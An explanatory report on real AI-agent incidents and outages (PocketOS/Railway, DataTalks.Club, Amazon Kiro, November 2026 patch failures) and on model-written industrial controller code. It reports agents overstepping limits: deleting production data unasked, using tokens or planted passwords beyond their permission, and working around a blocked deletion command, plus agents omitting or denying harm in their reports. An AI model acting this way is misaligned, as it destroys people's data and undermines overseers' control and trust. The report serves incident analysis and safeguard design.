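While waiting for AWS, Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He set up backups that Terraform does not manage, keeping earlier versions in case somebody deletes a file. He also automated a nightly test that builds a new database from the latest backup and queries it. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and instead reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

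He later gave the new website its own Terraform project but kept everything in one AWS account, because he considers a second account too much work for one person. An agent with his AWS permissions could therefore still reach the course platform, a risk he says he accepts.

### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is an account by its founder, Jer Crane, who was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

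The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume, which held the production database, with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

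Sources disagree about the date of the deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April, which fits Crane's remark that Railway had promoted one of its products on 23 April, the day before the deletion.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of them. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old, so all later bookings and sign-ups were missing. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of Crane's newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still charging them.

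Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. But in Crane's post, he had waited 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told Crane on 27 April that the company had recovered the data. The worst disruption was therefore shorter than the three days that the recent records were missing.

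### A token for domain names

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete any staging or production volume in the account. He writes that Railway gave no warning of this and that every Railway token is equally powerful.

Railway disputes the second point. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. The fourth kind, OAuth, lets users grant outside apps particular permissions. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

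Each side is partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, and Railway offered one. But the first three kinds of token, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a token works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for the live site, a token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume. Crane's complaint that he could not get domain access without deletion access is consistent with Abdelwahab's description.

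### Two routes to the same deletion

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. Abdelwahab explains in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, that a volume deleted through the dashboard stays recoverable for 48 hours. Only an administrator can delete a volume, using two-factor authentication if their account has it set up, and Railway emails the administrators so they can cancel the deletion.

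None of these protections applied to the agent's API request, which took effect without confirmation or delay. When sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the reply was that this older API command had never had the grace period. Railway had built its protections around its user interface, which scripts and agents bypassed by calling the API.

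The deletion also removed the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such a backup can be used to restore an earlier version of a table after a faulty update, because the volume still exists, but not after the volume itself is deleted.

In Abdelwahab's milder account, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway separately keeps off-site disaster copies whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy restored PocketOS's data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) attributes the recovery to Railway's own backups. Whichever copy it was, Crane could not reach it and for days did not know whether it existed, just as Grigorev had not known about the hidden snapshot at AWS.

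Kaya and colleagues also tested how agents treat a backup stored next to the data. They gave small models, run on a laptop, a series of database tasks with built-in hazards. With the databases' ordinary settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss of protected records, and in 215 of these the agent destroyed only the backup copy of the orders table. In most of the 215, the task was to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. In the others, the agent needed to free some space. An agent doing this kind of cleanup can easily mistake a backup for unneeded data.

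Railway now applies the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays deleting backups. It promised to reconsider how it presents token scope. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects. The server's fixed set of tools prevents only the actions it leaves out, and an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in saying that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

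### The agent's explanation

Crane's post became famous for what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every rule it was given.

The model's admission is weak evidence about the cause. The model wrote it after the event, in answer to a question that presupposed a fault, and could draw on the record of the session and its rules. It would probably have written a fluent admission whether or not that matched what led to the command. The request is on record, and Crane confirms that the quoted rules resemble Cursor's published ones and his own, but the part about guessing cannot be checked this way.

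The rule fits the deletion less well than the agent's confession suggests. As quoted, it forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a code repository, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted a storage volume through a web request, which is not a git command. In its reply, the agent reasonably stretched the rule to cover the deletion, but the rule as written did not mention this danger.

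Agents are unreliable even when reporting what they did. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents in closed test environments. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. There is little reason to expect agents to be more accurate about why they acted. Wang and colleagues instead looked for causes by changing one element of the situation and rerunning the session.

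The Terraform deletion did not recur in their tests. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three sessions with an old state file in place, and neither destroyed anything. No model reproduced the deletion in a simulated cloud, or the failure in a similar test based on Amazon's Kiro incident. Three sessions without a deletion cannot rule out even a fairly frequent mistake, and Wang and colleagues point out that the reports omit most of what the agent had seen before the command. Grigorev's agent ran `destroy` about an hour into the work, after some deletions had failed, and a short test may not recreate those conditions.

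### Safeguards that would have helped

| Safeguard | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Given, by the later account, and failed | Given, and failed |
| No route from the agent to production | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented the deletion |
| A person reads what will go | Would probably have prevented it | Impossible, as the API showed nothing |
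| Deletion protection or delay | Would have blocked the database's deletion | Would have allowed an undo |
| Separate, tested backup | Faster recovery | Faster recovery and a much smaller gap |

Kaya and colleagues compare the two incidents with a third, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 despite a ban on changes. In all three, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

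A warning that an agent reads just before it acts may prevent more harm than a general rule. Wang and colleagues tested situations in which models usually caused harm, adding a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, though other models still did so in up to 62%. Repeating an existing rule in the user's message left the rate of harm between 67% and 80%. A reply from Railway warning that the volume held a live database might therefore have helped, but such warnings aren't reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

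Production credentials should be kept where the agent cannot read them, because cutting off access to production works whatever the agent's reasons. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of losses involving AI, concludes that PocketOS had a rule against touching production but no technical barrier, since the agent could read the token and one request could delete both the data and its backups. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents with restricted accounts came across a planted administrator's password in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly after the database had denied them a request. The models were far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rate may not apply to it, but the sequence is close to what Crane describes.

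Blocking particular commands is less dependable. Grigorev retells a story from social media in which Codex, blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a short program that did the same thing. Kaya and colleagues similarly found that when a restricted account could not empty or drop a table, agents asked to free up space deleted rows from that table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The loss of original records on PostgreSQL stayed at 4.9% with restricted accounts because they still allowed ordinary row deletion.

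Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent to a phone. A confirmation step helps only if the person can see what is at stake. Grigorev could have refused `destroy`, but he had not seen the list of what it would delete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a 2026 study of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who did see what was coming. An agent's Terraform changes had already destroyed a set of user accounts, and an error message showed the developer that the next change would delete the accounts again. The developer stopped the agent and allowed it only to plan a recovery.

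Backups don't prevent deletions, but they limit how much data is lost. Kaya and colleagues also ran scripted mistakes on four kinds of database, without any AI model. Protected records were permanently lost after 68 of 80 mistakes, but after none once the researchers had set up the minimum backup that each database's makers describe. They took that backup just before each mistake, with no real work in between, so an actual company would lose more. PocketOS's old backup, for example, worked but was missing three months of bookings.

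### Older choices and the agents' part

At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev had created the security debt himself. He used one Terraform project for development, production and an unrelated website, kept its state file on a single laptop, and left the database unprotected from deletion. Each choice saved a little money or effort, and none had caused trouble before.

PocketOS and Railway were each responsible for part of the security debt. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway's API deleted data immediately, deleting a volume also deleted its backups, and the choice of tokens was confusing. PocketOS could have fixed its own part, but a scan of its code would not have revealed Railway's. At best, it would have reported a token in a file, without showing that a token meant for managing domain names could delete a database.

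A person could have caused either deletion. Railway introduced its 48-hour delay because customers sometimes deleted things by accident. Wang and colleagues collected incidents, 72 of which did real harm, and found no attacker in 62 of those. The most common cause among the 72 was an action on the wrong target, and they put the DataTalks.Club deletion in that category.

The agents did contribute to the deletions, though. Grigorev is sure that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`. He may be overestimating his own caution, but the agent had the information about the state file while he was the one who understood what the platform was worth. The agent played a larger part at PocketOS. An employee who met a mismatched credential in staging could also have searched unrelated files for a token and sent a deletion request straight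 to the API, but most would have asked a colleague first.

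## Outages at Amazon and US banks: how far AI was responsible

The founders of DataTalks.Club and PocketOS publicly described what their agents had done. Large organisations rarely publish that much about an outage, so outsiders often have only a short company statement and a few anonymous sources. Companies that sell AI tools have a reason to play down the tools' part in a failure, and headlines that blame AI attract readers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has explained one large outage in detail, and nobody has tied that outage to AI. The disputed cases are easier to judge when compared with it.

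### AWS, October 2025: an outage without AI

Late in the evening of 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order.

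Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. DynamoDB's name leads to many load balancers, machines that spread requests across servers, and AWS keeps adding and removing them. So a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists their addresses. Another program, the Enactor, applies the latest plan to DNS. Three copies of it run independently so that updates continue if one fails. Both programs are glue code, because they carry information about the load balancers into DNS.

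An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in place, but it does so only once, before it starts work. On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events comes from AWS:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes plan 10 and checks that it is newer than plan 9 | | 9 |
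| 2 | Falls behind because it has to retry several updates | Takes plan 50, checks it and applies it everywhere | 50 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and writes plan 10 over plan 50 | Starts a clean-up of plans much older than 50 | 10 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 10 | None |

The slow Enactor's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 3. When the clean-up deleted plan 10, DynamoDB's main address lost every entry. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours.

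A reviewer who read the check, the retry or the clean-up separately would have seen sensible code. The failure could happen only when all three combined with a long delay. Repeating the check at the moment of each write, or refusing to delete a plan in use, would probably have prevented it.

Restoring the addresses did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a record called a lease for each of its physical servers, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. EC2's management system then tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue, making it longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

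Other connections failed in ways their designers had not expected. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a system holding account data then sent it invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had prepared the site for that system to stop responding, but not for it to send invalid responses. Customers of the Redshift database in every region temporarily lost one way of logging in, because a defect made Redshift send requests to a service in Northern Virginia.

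AWS names no AI tool in this account. It calls the defect "latent", meaning that it was present before it caused trouble, but does not say who wrote the code or when. AI authorship therefore remains possible, though there is no evidence for it. A harmful change by an automated system is not by itself a sign of AI, because ordinary automation can also delete something important without anyone's approval, as it did in this outage.

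### Cost Explorer, December 2025: an agent's action or a misconfigured role

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to change a system that customers used, and it chose to delete the environment and create it again.

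In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and denied that AI was the cause. The company says that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give its length.

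Most of this is compatible with the newspaper's account. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it conceded that AI tools were involved when it called their involvement a coincidence. It did not specifically dispute in either of its published statements that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon and the newspaper disagree mainly over which part of the sequence to call the cause.

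Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But the role only made the deletion possible, and Kiro still chose it as the way to solve the problem. Whether an engineer would have done the same depends on what Kiro was trying to fix, which neither side describes. The role was security debt in the broad sense because, like the PocketOS token, it permitted more than the work required. The extra permissions did no harm until an agent used them.

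It is also unclear from the accounts whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Both can be true if somebody had switched off the requests or approved a series of actions in advance. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

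Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the company's insistence that the cause was user error. However, a reviewer can stop a mistaken deletion by either an engineer or an AI agent, so the new requirement is weak evidence for either explanation.

Several employees told the Financial Times about a second incident, which they said involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it also told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". That statement would still be true if an internal system or another part of Amazon had failed. Without a date or the name of a system, outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides are describing the same event.

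The Financial Times mentions an internal review of the December interruption that might settle several of these questions. Even if every detail of the newspaper's account is correct, the harm came from an action the agent took, not from a flaw in code it had written.

### Amazon's online shop, March 2026: advice from an old wiki

On 5 March 2026, many customers of Amazon's online shop could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. The outage lasted about six hours and was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). More than 22,000 users reported trouble to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon attributed the outage at the time to "a software code deployment".

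The evidence for AI involvement comes from an internal paper that Amazon staff prepared for a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times saw two versions. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also described the meeting as a routine weekly review.

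The internal phrase covers more than Amazon's denial does. A change can be AI-assisted because an agent wrote the code, ran the commands, or told an engineer what to do. Amazon's one acknowledged case is of the third kind, like the ventilation example in which an engineer receives a wrong procedure and carries it out. Staff could reasonably call that an AI-assisted change, and the company could still be correct that no AI-written code was involved.

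The numbers are harder to reconcile, because the paper described a pattern over several months and Amazon acknowledges one incident. Amazon's count may cover only the incidents that staff discussed at the meeting, in which case it doesn't contradict the earlier draft's statement about 2025. An editor might have removed the phrase because the evidence didn't support it or because it was embarrassing, so the deletion doesn't settle the matter. Neither Amazon nor the newspapers have published a list of the incidents and their causes, which would answer the question.

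It is also unclear which incident the wiki advice caused. Roytburg's headline links the advice to the retail site's crashes in general, but Amazon was explaining a single incident, which it did not identify. That incident may or may not have been the six-hour outage.

The agent was not the only weak point, since an outdated page can also mislead a person who reads it directly. But that person may notice that the page is four years old or mentions a system that no longer exists, while an agent's answer may leave those clues out. Agents that search all of a company's documents can also retrieve pages that employees had learned to ignore. Giving the source and date with each piece of advice would help, as would deleting old instructions, but neither replaces a check on the change itself.

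### Disputed approval rules at Amazon

Reports about Amazon's response mix up several measures, and the company confirms only one of them:

| Measure | Who reports it | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for access to production at AWS | Amazon, after the Cost Explorer interruption | Confirms it |
| Approval by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes that junior and mid-level engineers make | The Financial Times, from an email by Dave Treadwell | Denies that it requires this |
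| "Controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | CNBC, from a note by Treadwell | Denies new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

Treadwell is the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's online shop. According to CNBC, he also wrote that the company had not yet fully established good practices and safeguards for generative AI. His remarks are better evidence of concern among managers than of the cause of any particular outage.

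The email and the denial could both be accurate. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon then changed or never put into effect, and "controlled friction" could mean slower releases or extra tests with no additional approval. The two accounts therefore don't establish that senior approval became Amazon policy. They also don't rule out other kinds of extra scrutiny, because Amazon's denial covers only approval requirements.

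### Four US failures in November 2026

Several large US systems failed within a few days in November 2026, and many people discussed the failures as one event. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes security specialists who linked the disruption of work, banking and travel to hurried patches (software updates that close security flaws). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress there was no indication so far that the outages were related. The explanations differ by system.

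Microsoft's email and office services, including Outlook and Teams, failed for hours on 12 November. Veiga (2026), in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*, reports that a technical problem arose during an upgrade and that Microsoft saw no sign of an attack or of action by AI agents. An upgrade may include security fixes, but that explanation does not mention any.

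The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Its communications network had become unstable at 17 of its 22 en route control centres, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds were overwhelming ageing equipment. Early findings pointed to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered once L3Harris disconnected both sites.

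The parties still disagree about the router. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router that worsened after an upgrade from copper to fibre, and asked the manufacturer for a software change. The manufacturer had already said its device worked as the installer had configured it. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford blamed a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Bedford also told Congress the trouble began as early as 21 October, when an L3Harris technician tried to install new equipment at the Arkansas site, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

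None of these explanations involves AI or a rushed security fix. The specialists who included air travel in their general theory spoke in mid-November, before L3Harris and Bedford gave their fuller accounts. The FAA failure should therefore not count as evidence about AI-found flaws.

The case that hurried patching caused the failures is stronger for the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). On 16 November a problem at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions, and an internal NSA system failed at about the same time. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked both the NSA failure and the banking outages to badly implemented patches for flaws that AI models had discovered.

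Senator Warner's own words were more cautious. His *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026), issued on 17 November, addressed the outages in general terms, without identifying the affected systems or giving technical findings. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) quotes his view that the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems", and notes that he called this assessment preliminary.

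Another source is a report by the news outlet The Washington Sun, which *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises. Three anonymous people said to the outlet that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The three people and Warner's office may have heard the same briefings, so their accounts are not necessarily independent.

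In public, the organisations gave plainer explanations. JPMorgan told Veiga's news agency, the Associated Press, that a software bug had caused the incident and that it was isolated. Other banks' customers had been affected only in transactions with Chase. The NSA said that its service had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance and did not mention AI. Neither statement rules out a patch, because a patch can contain a bug and maintenance often includes installing patches. But an emergency fix would not usually be described as "scheduled" or "routine".

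A later statement supports the patching explanation. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that on 24 November Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, attributed recent banking glitches to security patching in real time. Moynihan is a better source than an anonymous official because he is named and has direct knowledge of his own bank. But he does not run JPMorgan, and his general remark is not a finding about the failure of 16 November.

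Hurried patching is therefore a plausible cause of at least some of the bank failures, but there is no proof for any particular one. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, claims more than the article, which describes system updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks. If the reports are right, AI models found flaws, people hurried to fix them, and some of the fixes broke something. None of the sources attributes either the patches or the flawed code to a coding agent. Warner saw "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack", according to Thompson (2026), in *Warner on recent tech outages*.

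### How a hurried repair breaks a working system

Fixing flaws faster can stop an organisation's security debt from growing, but each fix also changes a running system. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core infrastructure within hours, without the full round of tests. These patches may alter the operating system or network components on which everything else depends.

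Glue code is especially exposed to such changes because it relies on the exact behaviour of the systems on both sides. Suppose an AI tool finds that a town library's catalogue still accepts an outdated login method. The supplier issues a patch that turns the method off, and the library installs it the same afternoon. The patch is correct and the catalogue works, but a small script that sends overdue reminders still logs in the old way, so it fails that night. If the script keeps no log, staff may learn of the failure only when readers complain, and may not connect it with the patch.

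Testing the catalogue alone would not have revealed this, because somebody had to know that the script existed. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, similarly told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". If the library had installed thirty patches that afternoon, staff would also have had to work out which one to undo, and undoing it would have reopened the flaw.

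Many patches also require a restart. When many programs restart together, they may all try to reconnect at once and overload the service they need. EC2's management system was overloaded in a similar way in October 2025, when it had to renew a large number of leases, although no patch was involved. Other repairs interrupt a service by design. Moltbook, for example, went offline around the time it reset its agents' tokens.

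The number of patches matters as much as the hurry. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in its November 2026 updates, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to figures Reuters attributes to the security firm Qualys. Forlini mentions a report that Bank of America had 4,000 people, a quarter of them contractors, fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

An invented calculation shows what such a rise can do. Suppose that each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, and that the patches are independent of one another. The chance of at least one failure in a month is then:

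- with 60 patches, 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%
- with 1,200 patches, 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%.

If rushing doubles the risk of each patch to 1 in 500, the second figure rises to about 91%. In this example, most of the increase comes from the number of patches, so a bank could have many more outages even if its staff were as careful as before. Real patches often arrive in bundles and affect the same components, so the actual risk could be higher or lower.

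Waiting is also risky, because a published fix can help attackers find the flaw in systems that don't yet have it. The risk varies between flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, 1,363 (about 1.4%) were known to have been exploited. An organisation can therefore install some patches at once, starting with flaws that attackers already use and systems that face the internet, and test the others for longer. But attackers start exploiting some flaws only after the organisation has decided to wait.

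It also helps to limit how much can break at once. After the October 2025 outage, AWS decided to restrict how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, because faulty checks had taken healthy machines out of service. Installing a patch on a few machines first also limits the damage, provided those machines run the scripts and connectors that depend on the patched system.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini he expects the number of flaws being discovered and patched to peak and then decline as organisations repair the underlying problems. That is reasonable for old software, which contains a limited number of flaws, but the decline will take longer if agents add new flaws while staff fix the old ones.

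### What an account of an outage must contain

A company can meet its ordinary reporting standards without disclosing who wrote the code. AWS promises to publish a summary after failures that have broad and significant effects on customers. The summary must cover the extent of the impact, the contributing factors and the company's response. The Cost Explorer interruption was probably too small to qualify. AWS's detailed account of the DynamoDB failure met this standard but did not identify the author of the faulty code.

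Nobody can attribute an outage to agent-written code without knowing which change caused it and when that change took effect. Explanations such as "a software bug" and "a software code deployment" are too vague. AWS's description of the two Enactors is precise enough for an outside engineer to follow and criticise, although AWS did not publish the code.

The account must then establish who or what wrote the faulty lines. Version history can list an agent's work under a developer's name, so the agent's session log is better evidence. The log can also show whether the agent wrote code, ran commands or gave advice. An agent contributed to both the Cost Explorer deletion and the acknowledged retail incident, but by that distinction neither was a failure of agent-written code.

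There must also be evidence that the change caused the failure. Timing alone is weak evidence at an organisation that installs hundreds of patches a month, because nearly any failure there will come shortly after some change. The evidence is stronger if service returns when engineers reverse the change, or if the change causes the same failure in a test system. An account should also cover the permissions in force and what any reviewer saw, since these may explain why a flawed change reached customers.

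Showing that agents make outages more likely requires comparing how often agents' changes and people's changes cause them. Suppose that six of a company's ten outages begin with an agent's change. If agents write 60% of the changes, six is the number we would expect if agents and people caused outages equally often per change. If agents write only 20%, their outage rate per change is six times the human rate. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the numbers of changes and failures that others would need to check this.

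## Model-written code for industrial controllers and other physical equipment

The incidents described so far damaged data or interrupted services. When glue code connects a model to physical equipment, a wrong value can also move a machine. Several research groups have tested whether the control programs that language models write for such machines work, but not whether they are secure.

### How a command reaches a motor

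Suppose that the town library has a small lift that carries books between its three floors. A librarian picks a floor on a screen, and the supervisory software behind the screen sends the request to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a sturdy computer that runs one piece of equipment. The controller switches the lift's motor on and off through a relay. In outline, its program repeats a cycle called a scan:

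```
repeat 50 times a second:
    read the requested floor, the door switches and the position sensors
    work out whether the motor should run, and in which direction
    set the motor's relay
```

The program also keeps some values from one scan to the next, so its output depends on what happened earlier and for how long.

Glue code usually sits above the controller. For example, a script might take an AI assistant's reply about where some books belong, turn it into a floor number and pass that to a lift's supervisory software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. According to this guidance, organisations typically use language models in office networks and simpler predictive models closer to the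 equipment. A script that sends a language model's output to a lift connects the office network to the equipment.

Several protections can still stop a bad command after the script has sent it:

| Protection | In the book lift | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check | The controller refuses a request for floor 7 | A request for the wrong floor from 1 to 3 |
| Interlock | The motor cannot run while a door is open | A box that jams with the doors closed |
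| Timeout | The motor stops if the lift has not arrived after 30 seconds | Damage in the first 30 seconds |
| Separate safety system | A switch at the top of the shaft cuts the motor's power, whatever the controller does | Anything the switch cannot detect |

A timeout should leave the equipment in a safe state, and choosing that state requires knowledge of the equipment. A book lift should stop, but a fan that clears fumes should probably keep running.

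The first three protections are often part of the controller's own program, so they still work when an agent makes a mistake in the script above them. If an agent also writes the controller's program, only the separate safety system remains independent of the agent's mistakes.

### Timing, damage and delayed repairs

A correct command can do harm if it arrives late. A language model may take seconds to reply, which is fast enough to adjust a room's temperature but too slow to stop a lift at the right floor. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, especially when they take part in control.

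Physical damage is also harder to reverse than data loss. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS eventually got their data back, but restoring a backup does not repair a bent shaft or undo a chemical spill.

Repairs can take longer too. Operators often cannot safely change a controller's program while the equipment is running, so a fix waits for the next maintenance window. If a plant shuts down once a year and somebody finds a flaw a week after it restarts, the flaw may remain for another 51 weeks, even if the fix takes ten minutes. Until the fix is installed, the plant depends on the protections around the faulty code.

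### Programs that compile but behave wrongly

Engineers were using mathematical methods to check controller programs before language models began writing them. In formal verification, a tool called a model checker examines the states a program can reach and tries to prove that a stated property always holds, such as "the motor never runs while a door is open". *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) explains that the physics laboratory CERN built a platform for this kind of checking because faulty controller logic can damage property or injure people.

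Two systems from 2024 combined this kind of checking with language models. LLM4PLC sent errors from a compiler and a model checker back to the model, and an engineer guided the process. Agents4PLC divided planning, coding, debugging and checking among several agents. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes a framework, apparently LLM4PLC, that raised the rate of successful generation from 50% to 72%.

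For *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had engineers check the 117 tasks from Agents4PLC before reusing them. The engineers found contradictions, wrong constants and other faults, and revised 53 tasks. Success rates on the original tasks are therefore hard to interpret.

Tu and colleagues also built SemaPLC, a system that makes a model check its program against the requirements, compile it and run it before delivery. They tested it with seven models on the 117 separate tasks and on 65 tasks that required new code to fit into an existing industrial project. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran each generated program and a correct one with the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. Their benchmark has 301 tasks, and they tested eight models with four methods.

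| Test | Programs that compiled | Programs that behaved correctly | Security tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, separate tasks | 99.2% | 72.6% passed formal verification | No |
| Tu and colleagues, existing projects | 89.4% | Average score of 52.2 out of 100 for matching outputs | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 84.0% | 72.1% matched at every scan | No |

In Chen and colleagues' test, about one in seven of the programs that compiled behaved wrongly. Longer programs failed more often. When the models worked without extra checks, 87% of their programs passed if the correct version had at most 20 lines, but 49% if it had more than 80.

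One of the failures came from GPT-4o and involved only the order of a few lines. The task was a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move along by one place at each step. A library could use one to track books on a short conveyor, with a 1 for each position that holds a book and a 0 for each empty one. In outline, the model wrote:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

Suppose all four positions hold a book, and the conveyor moves one place without a new book arriving, so D0 is 0. The record should change from 1111 to 0111. But the first line overwrites Q0 before the second line copies it, so each later line copies the 0 and the record becomes 0000. The controller would then treat three books as missing. Writing the four lines in reverse order fixes the mistake.

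In the test, the output was wrong for two scans and then became correct after a reset. A tester who looked only at the end of the run would have passed the program. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs from five of the models that behaved incorrectly, and found that checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of them, while checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

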